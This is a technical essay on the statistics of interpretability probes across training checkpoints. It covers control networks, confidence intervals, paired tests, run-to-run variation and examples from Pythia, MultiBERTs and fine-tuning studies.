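When the errors are independent, their covariance is zero and the variances add. Subtracting a noisy control therefore makes the result noisier, although it removes the part of the score that an untrained network can achieve. Averaging *m* independent control seeds reduces the control's contribution to the variance from Var(*C*) to Var(*C*)/*m*.

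Suppose a trained model scores 0.60 and five control seeds score 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60. A researcher who uses only the first seed would report a gain of eight points, while one who uses only the last would report no gain. The control scores average 0.56, with a standard deviation of about 0.032, so the best estimate of the gain is four points.

If repeated training runs varied by the same amount, the gain measured with one control would have a standard deviation of √(0.032² + 0.032²), or about 0.045, more than the estimated gain. Averaging all five controls lowers this to about 0.035. More controls can't lower it below 0.032, because the remaining variation comes from the trained model. In the random-network test described earlier, one tie among five controls gives *p* = 2/6, so these data are weak evidence of any gain.

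The covariance term can reduce the error in the difference when both networks use the same test examples. An unusually hard set then lowers both scores, and part of the error cancels in the subtraction. Drawing separate examples for the control removes this benefit.

One random dictionary is sometimes enough to show that an analysis doesn't need a trained one. The fine-tuning study repeated its analysis with a single random dictionary in place of a trained sparse autoencoder and still detected the effect of fine-tuning. As the study acknowledges, this doesn't show that every random dictionary would work. A claim about the size of a gain needs more random draws.

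*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives some evidence on how many random draws a control needs. Its control disables randomly chosen attention heads in a trained model, to see whether disabling a suspected circuit does more damage. The paper originally used one random draw, then repeated the control with eight more. The results had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and 3.49 points in OLMoE, where the lowest and highest results were about 12 points apart. The paper recommends at least five draws when the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one enough when the effect is small. But a researcher with only one draw has to use it to judge whether the effect is small, and that draw may be unreliable.

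### Choosing a control

Two reasonable controls for the same experiment can give very different baselines. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests models of electrical brain recordings. On one dataset, a pretrained model scored 0.793 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Random versions of the same model scored 0.691, 0.696 and 0.687, while a random linear projection of the raw signal scored 0.505. The gain is 0.10 against the random model and 0.29 against the projection. Most of the difference between those two gains comes from what the architecture does to the signal before it has learned anything. (The paper reports no significance test for this comparison, partly because the same patients recur under every seed.)

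Each control keeps some things fixed and removes others, so the claim being tested should determine which control to use. The last column of the table covers checkpoint studies.

| Control | What it keeps | Question it answers | New control at each checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reinitialisation | Architecture | Could this architecture reach the score without training? | Only if the random weights copy the checkpoint's weight sizes |
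| Random layers, embeddings kept | Architecture and learned token vectors | What do the trained layers add to the embeddings? | Yes |
| Released step 0 | The weights from which this run started | How far has this run moved from its own start? | No |
| Shuffled labels | Activations, class balance and test split | Could the probe score this well with arbitrary labels? | Yes |
| Random rotation | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? | Yes |
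| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned by that step | What changed after that step? | No |

The first and third controls are both fully random networks, but Heap and colleagues found a difference between them in their sparse autoencoder experiments. Networks whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 checkpoint did, especially in the total size of the autoencoder's coefficients in larger models. The researchers suggest that the size of the weights changes during training and affects how activations grow from layer to layer. If so, a comparison with step 0 reflects changes in both the size of the weights and what they compute, and matching the size helps isolate the second.

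Step 0 can also mislead because it is a single network. Song and colleagues measured what fraction of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's deep-layer states fell in the region typical of trained models at different points in training. The fraction was 89% at step 0, almost zero by step 256, and a large majority at step 512. On this measure, the step 512 model has barely changed from step 0 but has changed almost completely from step 256, a partly trained control.

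Song and colleagues assign each checkpoint to the phase where most of its states lie, but they make an exception for step 0 and classify it as untrained because its activations were still drifting. The steps from one layer to the next had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. This is a good reason to doubt the 89%, but it depends on a second measurement. Testing more randomly initialized copies of this Pythia model would show whether its starting position was typical.

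Shuffled labels are useful for scores whose chance level depends on sample size. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026), a study of image-generating models, measures the information shared between labels and predictions. For unrelated labels, this measure would be zero in an unlimited sample but is above zero in any finite one. As a control, the study shuffles the labels separately within each data split and retrains its probes.

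A partly trained checkpoint is the strictest control in the table. If a researcher claims that a model learned grammar after learning which words are common, a checkpoint that already predicts word frequencies well is a fairer comparison than a random network, which has learned neither. Studies of fine-tuning use the base model in much the same way.

### One baseline or one for every checkpoint?

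A fixed baseline from step 0 is enough to test whether training contributed to the score, provided the researcher uses the same test examples, layer, probe settings and normalisation at every checkpoint. The distribution of scores from untrained networks is then the same for every checkpoint, so one set of untrained networks, initialised with the model's original settings and different random seeds, can serve as the baseline for the whole run. The released step 0 network is one member of that set.

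An error in a fixed baseline moves the whole gain curve up or down without changing its shape, but it can still change the step at which learning appears to begin. Suppose a model scores 0.56, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.68 at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and the researcher defines onset as the first gain above 0.05. The onset is step 2,000 if the control scores 0.52, but step 4,000 if it scores 0.60, which could happen with another seed of the same network.

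Each checkpoint needs its own control when the control uses something that training changes. If the control keeps the model's embeddings, they should come from the checkpoint being tested, because the final embeddings contain information learned after that checkpoint. Random weights matched in size to trained weights should likewise be matched to the weights at that checkpoint.

Shuffled-label and random-rotation controls use the checkpoint's own activations, whose geometry also changes during training. In the Pythia run, the number of directions in which a document's tokens varied fell sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again near the end. Arbitrary labels may be easier for a probe to fit at some of these stages than at others. Such a null can be stable, as Xu found for part of the noise distribution in attention scores, but the researcher has to check.

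Recomputing the null at each checkpoint reintroduces noise from random draws. If the trained score stays at 0.60 and the controls at five successive checkpoints happen to score 0.60, 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52, the gain rises steadily from 0 to 0.08. These five values would fall in that order by chance only 1 time in 120, but other orders also produce rises and dips unrelated to the model. Using the same random seeds and shuffles at every checkpoint removes much of this noise. Plotting the trained and control scores separately, alongside the gain, shows which score moved.

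## How much can a small evaluation split move a curve?

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the evaluation split, the held-out examples used to test it. If the split contains 100 sentences, swapping them for another 100 of the same kind can easily change the score by five or ten points, even with the same network and probe.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose that a probe would correctly label a fraction *p* of all the sentences the researcher could have chosen. Score each of *n* test sentences as *X* = 1 if the probe is right and *X* = 0 if it is wrong. The mean of *X* is *p*. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of *X*² is also *p*, so the variance of *X* is *p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*). If the sentences are independent, their variances add, and the number of correct answers has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The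 standard deviation of the accuracy, known as its standard error, is therefore

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About 95% of evaluation splits give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy *p*. Near *p* = 0.5, that means 14 percentage points either way with 50 sentences, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000. Halving this margin takes four times as many sentences.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting error bars for question-and-answer tests of language models, which rarely included them at the time. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. Interpretability researchers need the same assumption to claim that a model represents grammatical number in general, and not only in 100 particular sentences.

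### Small samples and extreme scores

The usual 95% interval is the observed accuracy *p̂* plus or minus 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). It assumes the accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and it uses *p̂* in place of the unknown *p*. Both approximations can be poor in small samples. If a probe gets 20 out of 20 sentences right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

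Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show both failures on a real 20-question test of tool use. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation in large samples. They also simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also did poorly. For a single accuracy, they recommend a Bayesian interval or Wilson's 1927 interval.

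The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed accuracy would be within 1.96 standard errors. The standard error comes from that *p* and not from *p̂*:

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

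The interval's centre is roughly the accuracy after adding two right answers and two wrong ones to the data. The interval always has some width and stays between 0% and 100%. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct out of 20, and from 76% to 99% for 19 out of 20.

The correction is much smaller in the middle of the range. For 60 out of 100, the normal interval is 50.4% to 69.6% and the Wilson interval is 50.2% to 69.1%. Many probe curves start near 50%, where the number of sentences affects the interval far more than the choice of formula.

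### How high can pure noise score?

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier in brain decoding, where they use classifiers to predict from brain recordings what a person saw or intended to do. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) generated 100 datasets of random noise, divided each into arbitrary classes, and ran three common classifiers with tenfold cross-validation. With two classes, chance accuracy was 50%, but some results on small datasets reached 70%.

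They got similar results from real recordings of eight people, taken just before each event, when the brain could not yet contain information about it.

The last column of the table gives their thresholds for two equally likely classes. A classifier that only guesses will exceed them less than 5% of the time.

| Test items | 95% half-width near 50% | Accuracy to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.9 points | 70.0% |
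| 40 | 15.5 points | 62.5% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 58.0% |
| 200 | 6.9 points | 56.0% |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 53.6% |

Changing the cross-validation did not reduce the spread. Five folds gave about the same spread as ten, and testing on one item at a time widened it. Repeating the procedure 20 times with new random divisions made almost no difference, because it reused the same items.

These thresholds also assume that the predictions are independent, which isn't true in cross-validation. In tenfold cross-validation, any two of the ten probes share eight-ninths of their training examples, so their errors tend to be related and the *p*-values can be too small. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire cross-validation many times. In their simulations, Combrisson and Jerbi found permutation thresholds only slightly stricter than those in the table,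 but they cite other work that found larger discrepancies with fewer than 100 samples.

Beating these thresholds shows only that a probe does better than guessing. A probe on an untrained network can do that too, as the part-of-speech experiment showed.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same items

Suppose a probe scores 60% at step 1,000 and 70% at step 2,000, each time on the same 100 sentences. Because the sentences are the same, part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, as it does when a trained model and its control share test examples. The separate Wilson intervals, 50% to 69% and 60% to 78%, don't account for this, so their overlap doesn't show that the rise could easily be noise.

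A paired comparison uses the change on each sentence. If the probe went from wrong to right on *b* sentences and from right to wrong on *c*, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is approximately

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Sentences with the same result at both checkpoints don't affect the change in accuracy, so McNemar's exact test uses only the ones that changed. If the probe is equally accurate at both checkpoints, each changed sentence is as likely to be a gain as a loss. With 14 gains and 4 losses, the chance of at least 14 gains in 18 changes is 4,048/262,144, or 0.015. Doubling that chance to allow for an equally large fall gives *p* = 0.03.

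| Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Gain | Approximate 95% interval | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 10 points | 2 to 18 points | 0.03 |
| 25 | 15 | 10 points | −2 to 22 points | 0.15 |

Both rows fit accuracies of 60% and 70%. The rise is fairly good evidence of a change in the first row but weak evidence in the second. A reader who has only the two percentages, or only their separate error bars, can't tell which row applies.

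When item-level results are missing, the standard error of a single score can serve as a rough estimate of the standard error of a paired difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the two were about equal across many tests and pairs of language models. For a score of 60% on 100 items, this gives 4.9 points, between the 4.1 and 6.2 points in the two examples. Wang's data come from models answering questions, so the rule may not hold for probes on neighbouring checkpoints.

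Researchers can also calculate in advance how many items they need. To detect a gain of δ in 80% of experiments, at the 5% significance level, Miller's formula becomes

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *v*/δ²

for a probe that always gives the same answer to the same input. Here *v* is the variance of the change on one item. Using plausible values, Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 970 questions. For a 10-point gain, the first pattern in the table would need about 130 sentences and the second about 310. Even the more favourable pattern therefore needs more than 100 sentences for a reliable experiment.

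### Smooth curves and noisy curves

A training curve may look more precise than it is because every point uses the same sentences. An easy split can raise the whole curve by several points without making it any rougher. If the activations barely change across ten successive checkpoints, ten scores of 58% amount to little more than one measurement of one set of sentences. Wang makes the general point that the wobble in a training curve doesn't show how much the scores would change with different questions.

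Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tracked benchmark scores over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. A one-point rise between two checkpoints on such a test could be part of this variation.

Heineman and colleagues averaged scores from several checkpoints, which made their predictions about larger models more reliable. In one of Wang's examples, two models were trained separately from the same checkpoint, and one scored higher on 500 programming tasks throughout training. An unpaired analysis couldn't distinguish them reliably. A paired analysis, which compares the models task by task, put the difference at 1.7 standard errors. Also averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5.

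Much of that improvement came from averaging out randomness in the models' answers. A fixed probe applied to fixed activations has no such randomness, so averaging may help it less. Averaging also makes it harder to tell when a change happened during training, which is a serious drawback if the finding is about that timing.

### What the usual error bars leave out

The formulas so far assume that the probe is fixed, that the test items are independent, and that the researcher chose the layer and checkpoint without looking at the test scores. Since all the checkpoints come from one training run, the error bars can't cover variation between runs.

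Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint can also move the curve, because the probe may change with its random seed or training examples even if the activations stay the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's language models, trained 100 seeds of each probe, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and identified this choice of seed as the main source of uncertainty in the result. Its error bars for probes therefore show how results might vary with another 100 seeds, while its error bars for language models show how results might vary with other test questions. A probe curve needs to account for variation from both the seeds and the test questions.

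*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) refits its probes on random subsets. From a dataset of 2,000 sentences, for example, it fits a probe on 1,600, tests it on the other 400, and repeats this with new random splits. The spread of the results shows how sensitive the probe is to its training data. The study compares the scores with a null distribution using a *t*-test, which treats the runs as independent even though they draw on the same 2,000 sentences. More runs can therefore shrink the *p*-value without adding new sentences. The study also requires the average score to clear a separate threshold, which gives some protection against tiny but statistically significant differences.

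Another option is to fit the probe once and keep it fixed, so that refitting can't move the curve. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this with one probe for true and false statements, applied to models fine-tuned from a common starting point. However, a frozen probe may fit later checkpoints less well, so a fall in its score is still ambiguous.

#### Sentences from shared templates

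Test sentences often come from templates, such as "The [noun] near the [noun] is tall", with different words filled in. If a probe handles one sentence from a template correctly, it will probably handle the others too. For templates with *m* sentences each, and a correlation of ρ between results within a template, the variance of the accuracy is larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 200 sentences from 20 templates and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 200 sentences give about as much precision as 54 independent ones, so the half-width near 50% is about 13 points instead of 7.

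Miller measured this effect on language-model tests that ask several questions about each passage of text. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times larger on DROP but only 10% larger on RACE-H. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that the adjusted confidence intervals can still be too narrow when there are few groups.

Shared templates can also raise the score itself if sentences from one template appear in both the training and test folds, because the probe may then recognise the template instead of the property. Keeping each group in a single fold prevents this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models use their written reasoning, kept all the items derived from each question in a single fold, and probe accuracy changed by less than two points on every task. So its probes probably didn't rely on recognising the questions. This result is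 of little help in judging the width of the error bars, since items from the same question could still succeed or fail together.

#### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often report the layer with the highest accuracy. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at each of a model's 24 layers on 100 sentences, where chance accuracy is 50% and no layer contains the information being probed for. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 60% on average. Searching across 19 checkpoints as well would raise the best score to about 65%. The real inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but an ordinary error bar around the best score doesn't account for it.

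Choosing the best layer separately at each checkpoint could create a rising curve even when no layer has improved. If the layers have similar activations early in training, their probes make similar errors, and the best score is only slightly higher than a typical one. If the layers become more different later, their probes' errors become more independent and the best score rises. Selecting the layer on separate validation examples removes this bias.

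In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the researchers injected one of nine sentences into a model's activations and trained a probe to identify it, keeping trials based on the same passage in the same fold. They read the activations at layer 24 for the whole trajectory, which stops the choice of layer from moving the curve. But they chose where and how strongly to inject the sentence because those settings gave the best answers in the released model. Earlier checkpoints might have done better with other settings, so part of a rise towards the end could reflect the choice of injection settings.

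### The Ignition Index

Several of these problems appear together in a training story by Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*. The paper draws on global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which a strong enough signal suddenly becomes available throughout the brain. Rahbar looked for a similar transition across the layers of language models by training a linear probe at each layer ℓ and fitting an S-shaped curve to its accuracy:

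*f*(ℓ) = *y*min + (*y*max − *y*min) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

The index is β, the steepness of the curve. A high value means that accuracy rises over only a few layers.

Rahbar ran a shuffled-label control on 11 finished models. The index averaged 113.1 with the real labels and 11.8 with shuffled ones. Six models, including the Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, scored exactly zero on the control. This is good evidence that, in finished models, the index depends on a relation between the activations and the labels.

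The training story comes from 19 checkpoints of those two Pythia models, each evaluated on only 200 sentences per task. In the smaller model, PELT, an algorithm that looks for shifts in a series' level, found a changepoint at step 256. The index averaged 39.57 before that step and 66.02 from then on. Rahbar interprets this 67% increase as an early phase transition, well before induction heads form. PELT found no changepoint in the larger model.

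One checkpoint can account for the whole increase in the smaller model's average index, from about 40 before step 256 to 66 over the ten checkpoints from step 256 onwards. The index peaked near 300 at step 1,000, and Rahbar considers this peak a likely artefact of fitting the S-shaped curve to noisy data from 200 sentences. Removing a value of 300 lowers the later average to about 40.

Rahbar had predicted a jump when induction heads formed, followed by a steady increase, but the series shows neither. The index was roughly 40 to 55 from step 0 to step 128, and mostly 10 to 30 from step 4,000 onwards, so on this measure the untrained network had a sharper transition than most of the later checkpoints.

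Steepness is also hard to estimate from noisy accuracies. Even if all 200 sentences count towards the test score, each layer's accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points near 50%. If the researcher holds out only a fifth of them for testing, the standard error is about 8 points, and one layer that scores high by chance can look like the start of a sharp rise. In the main experiments, 116 of 504 fits hit the maximum allowed value of 300, mostly on heavily masked inputs where probes were near chance. Noise can therefore produce a very high index as well as a low one.

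Rahbar states that using 200 sentences did not significantly change the relative order of the results, but the appendix cited for this contains no comparison of sample sizes. The larger model's index is 175.65 in the main results and near zero at the last checkpoint of the training series. The two analyses may average over different tasks or amounts of masking, but smaller changes in the series are hard to trust without an explanation for such a large gap.

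The paper reports shuffled-label results only for finished models, so the control's near-zero scores can't rule out noise at step 256 or step 1,000, where the data were much sparser. Running the control at those checkpoints would take fairly little compute, since the researcher could reuse the saved activations and refit only the probes. If shuffled labels also produced values near 300 at step 1,000, that would confirm Rahbar's own suspicion about the peak.

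## How many training runs does a claim about training need?

With 10,000 test sentences, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is at most half a percentage point. That standard error applies to a single training run and doesn't include how much accuracy would vary between runs with different random seeds. The seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data, so changing it produces a different model from the same training procedure.

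Suppose that runs of one recipe vary in probe accuracy at step 2,000 with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a researcher averages *R* runs, each tested on the same *n* sentences, the variance of the average is roughly

σ²(run)/*R* + σ²(item)/*n*.

With one run and 10,000 sentences, the first term is 9 squared points and the second is at most 0.25, so testing on a million sentences would barely reduce the total. The researcher also can't estimate the first term from a single run, and so can't say how uncertain the result is.

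The unit of replication is what a researcher would have to repeat to check a claim. For a claim about a training recipe, that is a whole training run. Measurements across a Pythia model's 154 checkpoints, its layers and its test sentences all come from one run, so together they count as one observation.

Thousands of papers had studied BERT through a few released sets of weights. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The MultiBERTs* that a result about one set of weights need not hold for the training procedure that produced it. They trained 25 new BERT models with different seeds and saved 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The original BERT scored within the range of the new models on most benchmarks, but it beat all 25 on one and did worse than all 25 on another, perhaps partly because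 the training set-ups differed slightly.

They also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which draws a random sample of runs and a separate random sample of test items, both with replacement, and recomputes the average score. Repeating this many times gives an error bar that covers uncertainty from both the choice of runs and the choice of test items.

### The rerun band

Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further, so repeating a run takes little compute. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* reran fine-tuning to test how much of the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one would recur. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, for 29 steps on examples of calling software functions. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights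 and trains small matrices added to them.

The study describes each model by a co-activation graph:

1. Run 500 prompts through the model and take the last token's activations at layers 14 and 22.
2. Convert each activation vector into 50 active features with sparse autoencoders trained on the base model.
3. For each pair of a layer-14 feature and a layer-22 feature, multiply the two activations on every prompt and average the products, counting only the 2,000 largest on each prompt.
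4. Keep the 10,000 pairs with the largest averages as the graph's edges.

If *E* and *E*′ are the edge sets of two models, the distance between them is

*D* = 1 − |*E* ∩ *E*′| / |*E* ∪ *E*′|.

*D* is 0 for identical graphs and 1 for graphs that share no edges. If each graph has *x* edges that the other lacks, *D* = 2*x*/(10,000 + *x*).

The fine-tuned models were at a distance of 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the base, so fine-tuning had replaced about 300 of the 10,000 edges. But four SFT runs that differed only in their seed were 0.0344 to 0.0381 from one another (the rerun band), or about 175 to 195 edges. A researcher with one fine-tuned model would have credited SFT with 300 changes, many of which a second run would not have reproduced.

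Still, every SFT run was further from the base model than any two runs were from each other. The study also made this comparison for two other training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

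| Method and model | Distance between runs | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
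| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The first row counts four reruns and the original SFT model. SFT passes clearly on both models. DPO is at the edge of its band, and the result depends on what changes between runs. The DPO runs in the table all saw their data in the same order. When the researchers trained four more 29-step runs that also shuffled the data, none fell outside its band.

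GRPO taught the model its task but did not detectably change the graph. Accuracy on 100 held-out questions rose by about 36 points, with a 95% interval of 21 to 50. The five GRPO runs differed in length, and one used a modified reward, which probably widened their band. The study therefore treats the graph result as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

Even the SFT result is only about which features are active together. When the researchers disrupted the features behind the changed edges, the results were too mixed to show that SFT had changed the model's mechanism.

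### A reinforcement-learning signature in the base model

In the GRPO graph, the most strongly connected 1% of active layer-22 features receive 42.9% of the total edge weight. Someone who had only the trained model might compare this with a graph whose weights have been shuffled among its edges. Shuffling the base model's graph gives about 33%, with a standard deviation of half a point, so a concentration near 43% is about 20 standard deviations above chance. They could easily report this as a signature of reinforcement learning.

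The figure for the base model is 42.7%, so the concentration was there before any reinforcement learning. The shuffled graph could not have shown this because it only tests whether the concentration is greater than random. The study's remedy, which it calls a matched-base control, is to compute the same statistic on the base model, with the same autoencoders and prompts, and attribute only the difference to training. Here the difference is 0.2 points.

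Measuring the spread across reruns would not have revealed this mistake. All the GRPO runs started from the same base and would have shown the same concentration, so they would have appeared to replicate the finding.

### A trend that came from the hardware

The study's first version reported that DPO's effect depended on the amount of training. None of the four runs fell outside the band at 12 steps, two fell outside it at 29 steps, and all four did at 60. This looks like a change that gradually rises above the noise as training continues.

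The researchers later found that they had built the base model's graph on one type of graphics processor and most of the others on different types. Rebuilding the base graph on newer hardware, with the same weights, code and prompts, moved it by 0.0367, about as far as a new training seed would. Rebuilding graphs on their original type of processor reproduced them exactly. The shift probably occurs because different processors round low-precision arithmetic differently, which reorders the edges near the 10,000-edge cut-off.

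When every graph was rebuilt on one type of processor, the counts became three, one and three out of four, and the study withdrew its claim of a trend. The average distance from the base had been nearly flat all along, at 0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342 in the rebuilt graphs. Counting runs outside the band had made tiny differences near its edge look like a trend. The same could happen in a study that analyses early checkpoints on one machine and late ones on another.

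### Why a large z-score does not replace more runs

The original SFT model's similarity to the base is 17.8 standard deviations below the average similarity between SFT runs. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, the *p*-value would be extremely small. But the standard deviation comes from six pairwise similarities among only four runs, and similarities that share a run are not independent.

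The study derives a limit that needs no assumption about the distribution. The null hypothesis is that the base behaves like one more run of the recipe. Formally, the base and the *k* runs are exchangeable, meaning relabelling them would not change the probability of any result.

Call a network the odd one out if it is further from every other network than any of those others are from each other. Two networks, A and C, can't both be the odd one out. If A is, then A is further than C from any third network G. If C is, then C is further than A from G, which is a contradiction. Under exchangeability, each of the *k* + 1 networks has the same probability of being the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base is at most

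1/(*k* + 1).

Four runs and the base make five networks, so the limit is 1/5. The base was the odd one out, which gives *p* ≤ 0.20, and this bound would be the same if the fine-tuned models had been ten times further away. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 runs, all outside the band. The researchers later trained 20, and all were outside, giving *p* ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048. Those runs form 190 pairs, but the number of pairs doesn't affect the bound.

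The large gap in the four-run result is still persuasive if we assume that run-to-run distances rarely jump to nearly twice their usual size. The replication on Llama supports this assumption, but four runs can barely test it because it concerns the distribution of distances.

Comparing two recipes can take fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved further from the base than any of the four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and the groups separate completely in two of them, so *p* = 2/70 = 1/35. This comparison doesn't treat the base as another run. However, the DPO recipe's learning rate was ten times lower, which could explain much of the gap.

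#### Is the base really like another run?

All the runs start from the base, so treating it as exchangeable with them is a modelling choice, as the study acknowledges. Suppose each run replaces *x* edges of the base graph at random. Two runs will mostly replace different edges, so each will have about 2*x* edges that the other lacks, but only *x* that the base lacks. The base will therefore be closer to each run than the runs are to each other, and will almost never be the odd one out.

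If training also makes *y* changes that are the same in every run, each run differs from the base by *x* + *y* edges, but the runs still differ from each other by about 2*x*. The base falls outside the band only if *y* is larger than *x*. In this simple model, a reproducible change could make up as much as half of the total movement and go undetected, which is a good reason not to read GRPO's result as "no effect". Real noise doesn't fit the model exactly, because it mostly affects edges near the cut-off and different runs may swap the same ones. The study does not claim that its test is always cautious.

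The same reasoning applies to onset dates, where exchangeability is easier to accept. If *k* runs of one recipe have each given an onset, the next run is as likely as any of them to have the earliest or the latest. The chance that its onset falls outside the observed range is therefore at most 2/(*k* + 1). This bound is 50% after three runs and 18% after ten, and it takes 39 runs to reach 5%.

### What repeated pretraining runs have in common

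In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe the largest public resource for checking whether training stories hold across random seeds. They did nine new training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Including the original models, there are ten runs per size.

The broad timing of improvements was consistent across runs. Probe scores for properties such as part of speech began to improve around step 1,000 and levelled off around step 10,000 in most cases. Benchmark accuracy also improved mostly after step 1,000. Individual answers were less stable. Agreement between runs of the same size, measured from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), was about 0.7 around step 1,000 and only about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models agreed more early on because they all gave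 the same wrong default answers.

They also used a statistical model to assign every checkpoint to one of five states, based on properties of the weights such as their size and variance. The table shows when runs of three sizes moved from one state to the next, with the spread across seeds.

| Parameters | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
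| 160 million | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410 million | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

A single run would have given good dates for the 160-million-parameter model, but could have been wrong by tens of thousands of steps for the 410-million-parameter model, even with two unstable runs of that size left out of the table. The loss spiked and performance dropped suddenly in those two runs, which were the only outliers among the 50.

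Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used the new seeds to study previous-token attention heads, which induction heads depend on. In nine seeds at each of four model sizes, the strongest such head appeared between about steps 512 and 2,000. Public checkpoints are sparse in this period, so the timing could differ between seeds by several hundred steps without the checkpoints showing it. The heads' positions in the network varied considerably more than their timing.

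The number of heads that do a job can also vary between runs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested all ten 160-million-parameter runs on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. They replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from a sentence that has the other answer, and counted a set of heads as sufficient if this changed the model's preference on more than 90% of prompts. Every run answered at least 91% of prompts correctly. The smallest sufficient set had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads.

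In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the smallest sufficient set they found changed size twelve times between step 20,000 and the end of training, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. A researcher who studied one run at one checkpoint might correctly report that a single head carries the answer, but this could be false for another seed or a later checkpoint.

The pretraining seed can also affect what a model learns in fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities in the same region, and tested it on angles between cities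 in different regions. Accuracy on this test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

They fine-tuned seven of the models again with 14 different seeds. For most of these models, results varied much less between fine-tuning seeds than between pretraining seeds, although models near the boundary between success and failure were more sensitive. Repeating the fine-tuning 14 times from one base model therefore tests only one pretraining run. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature* has the same limitation because all its Qwen runs began from one pretrained model.

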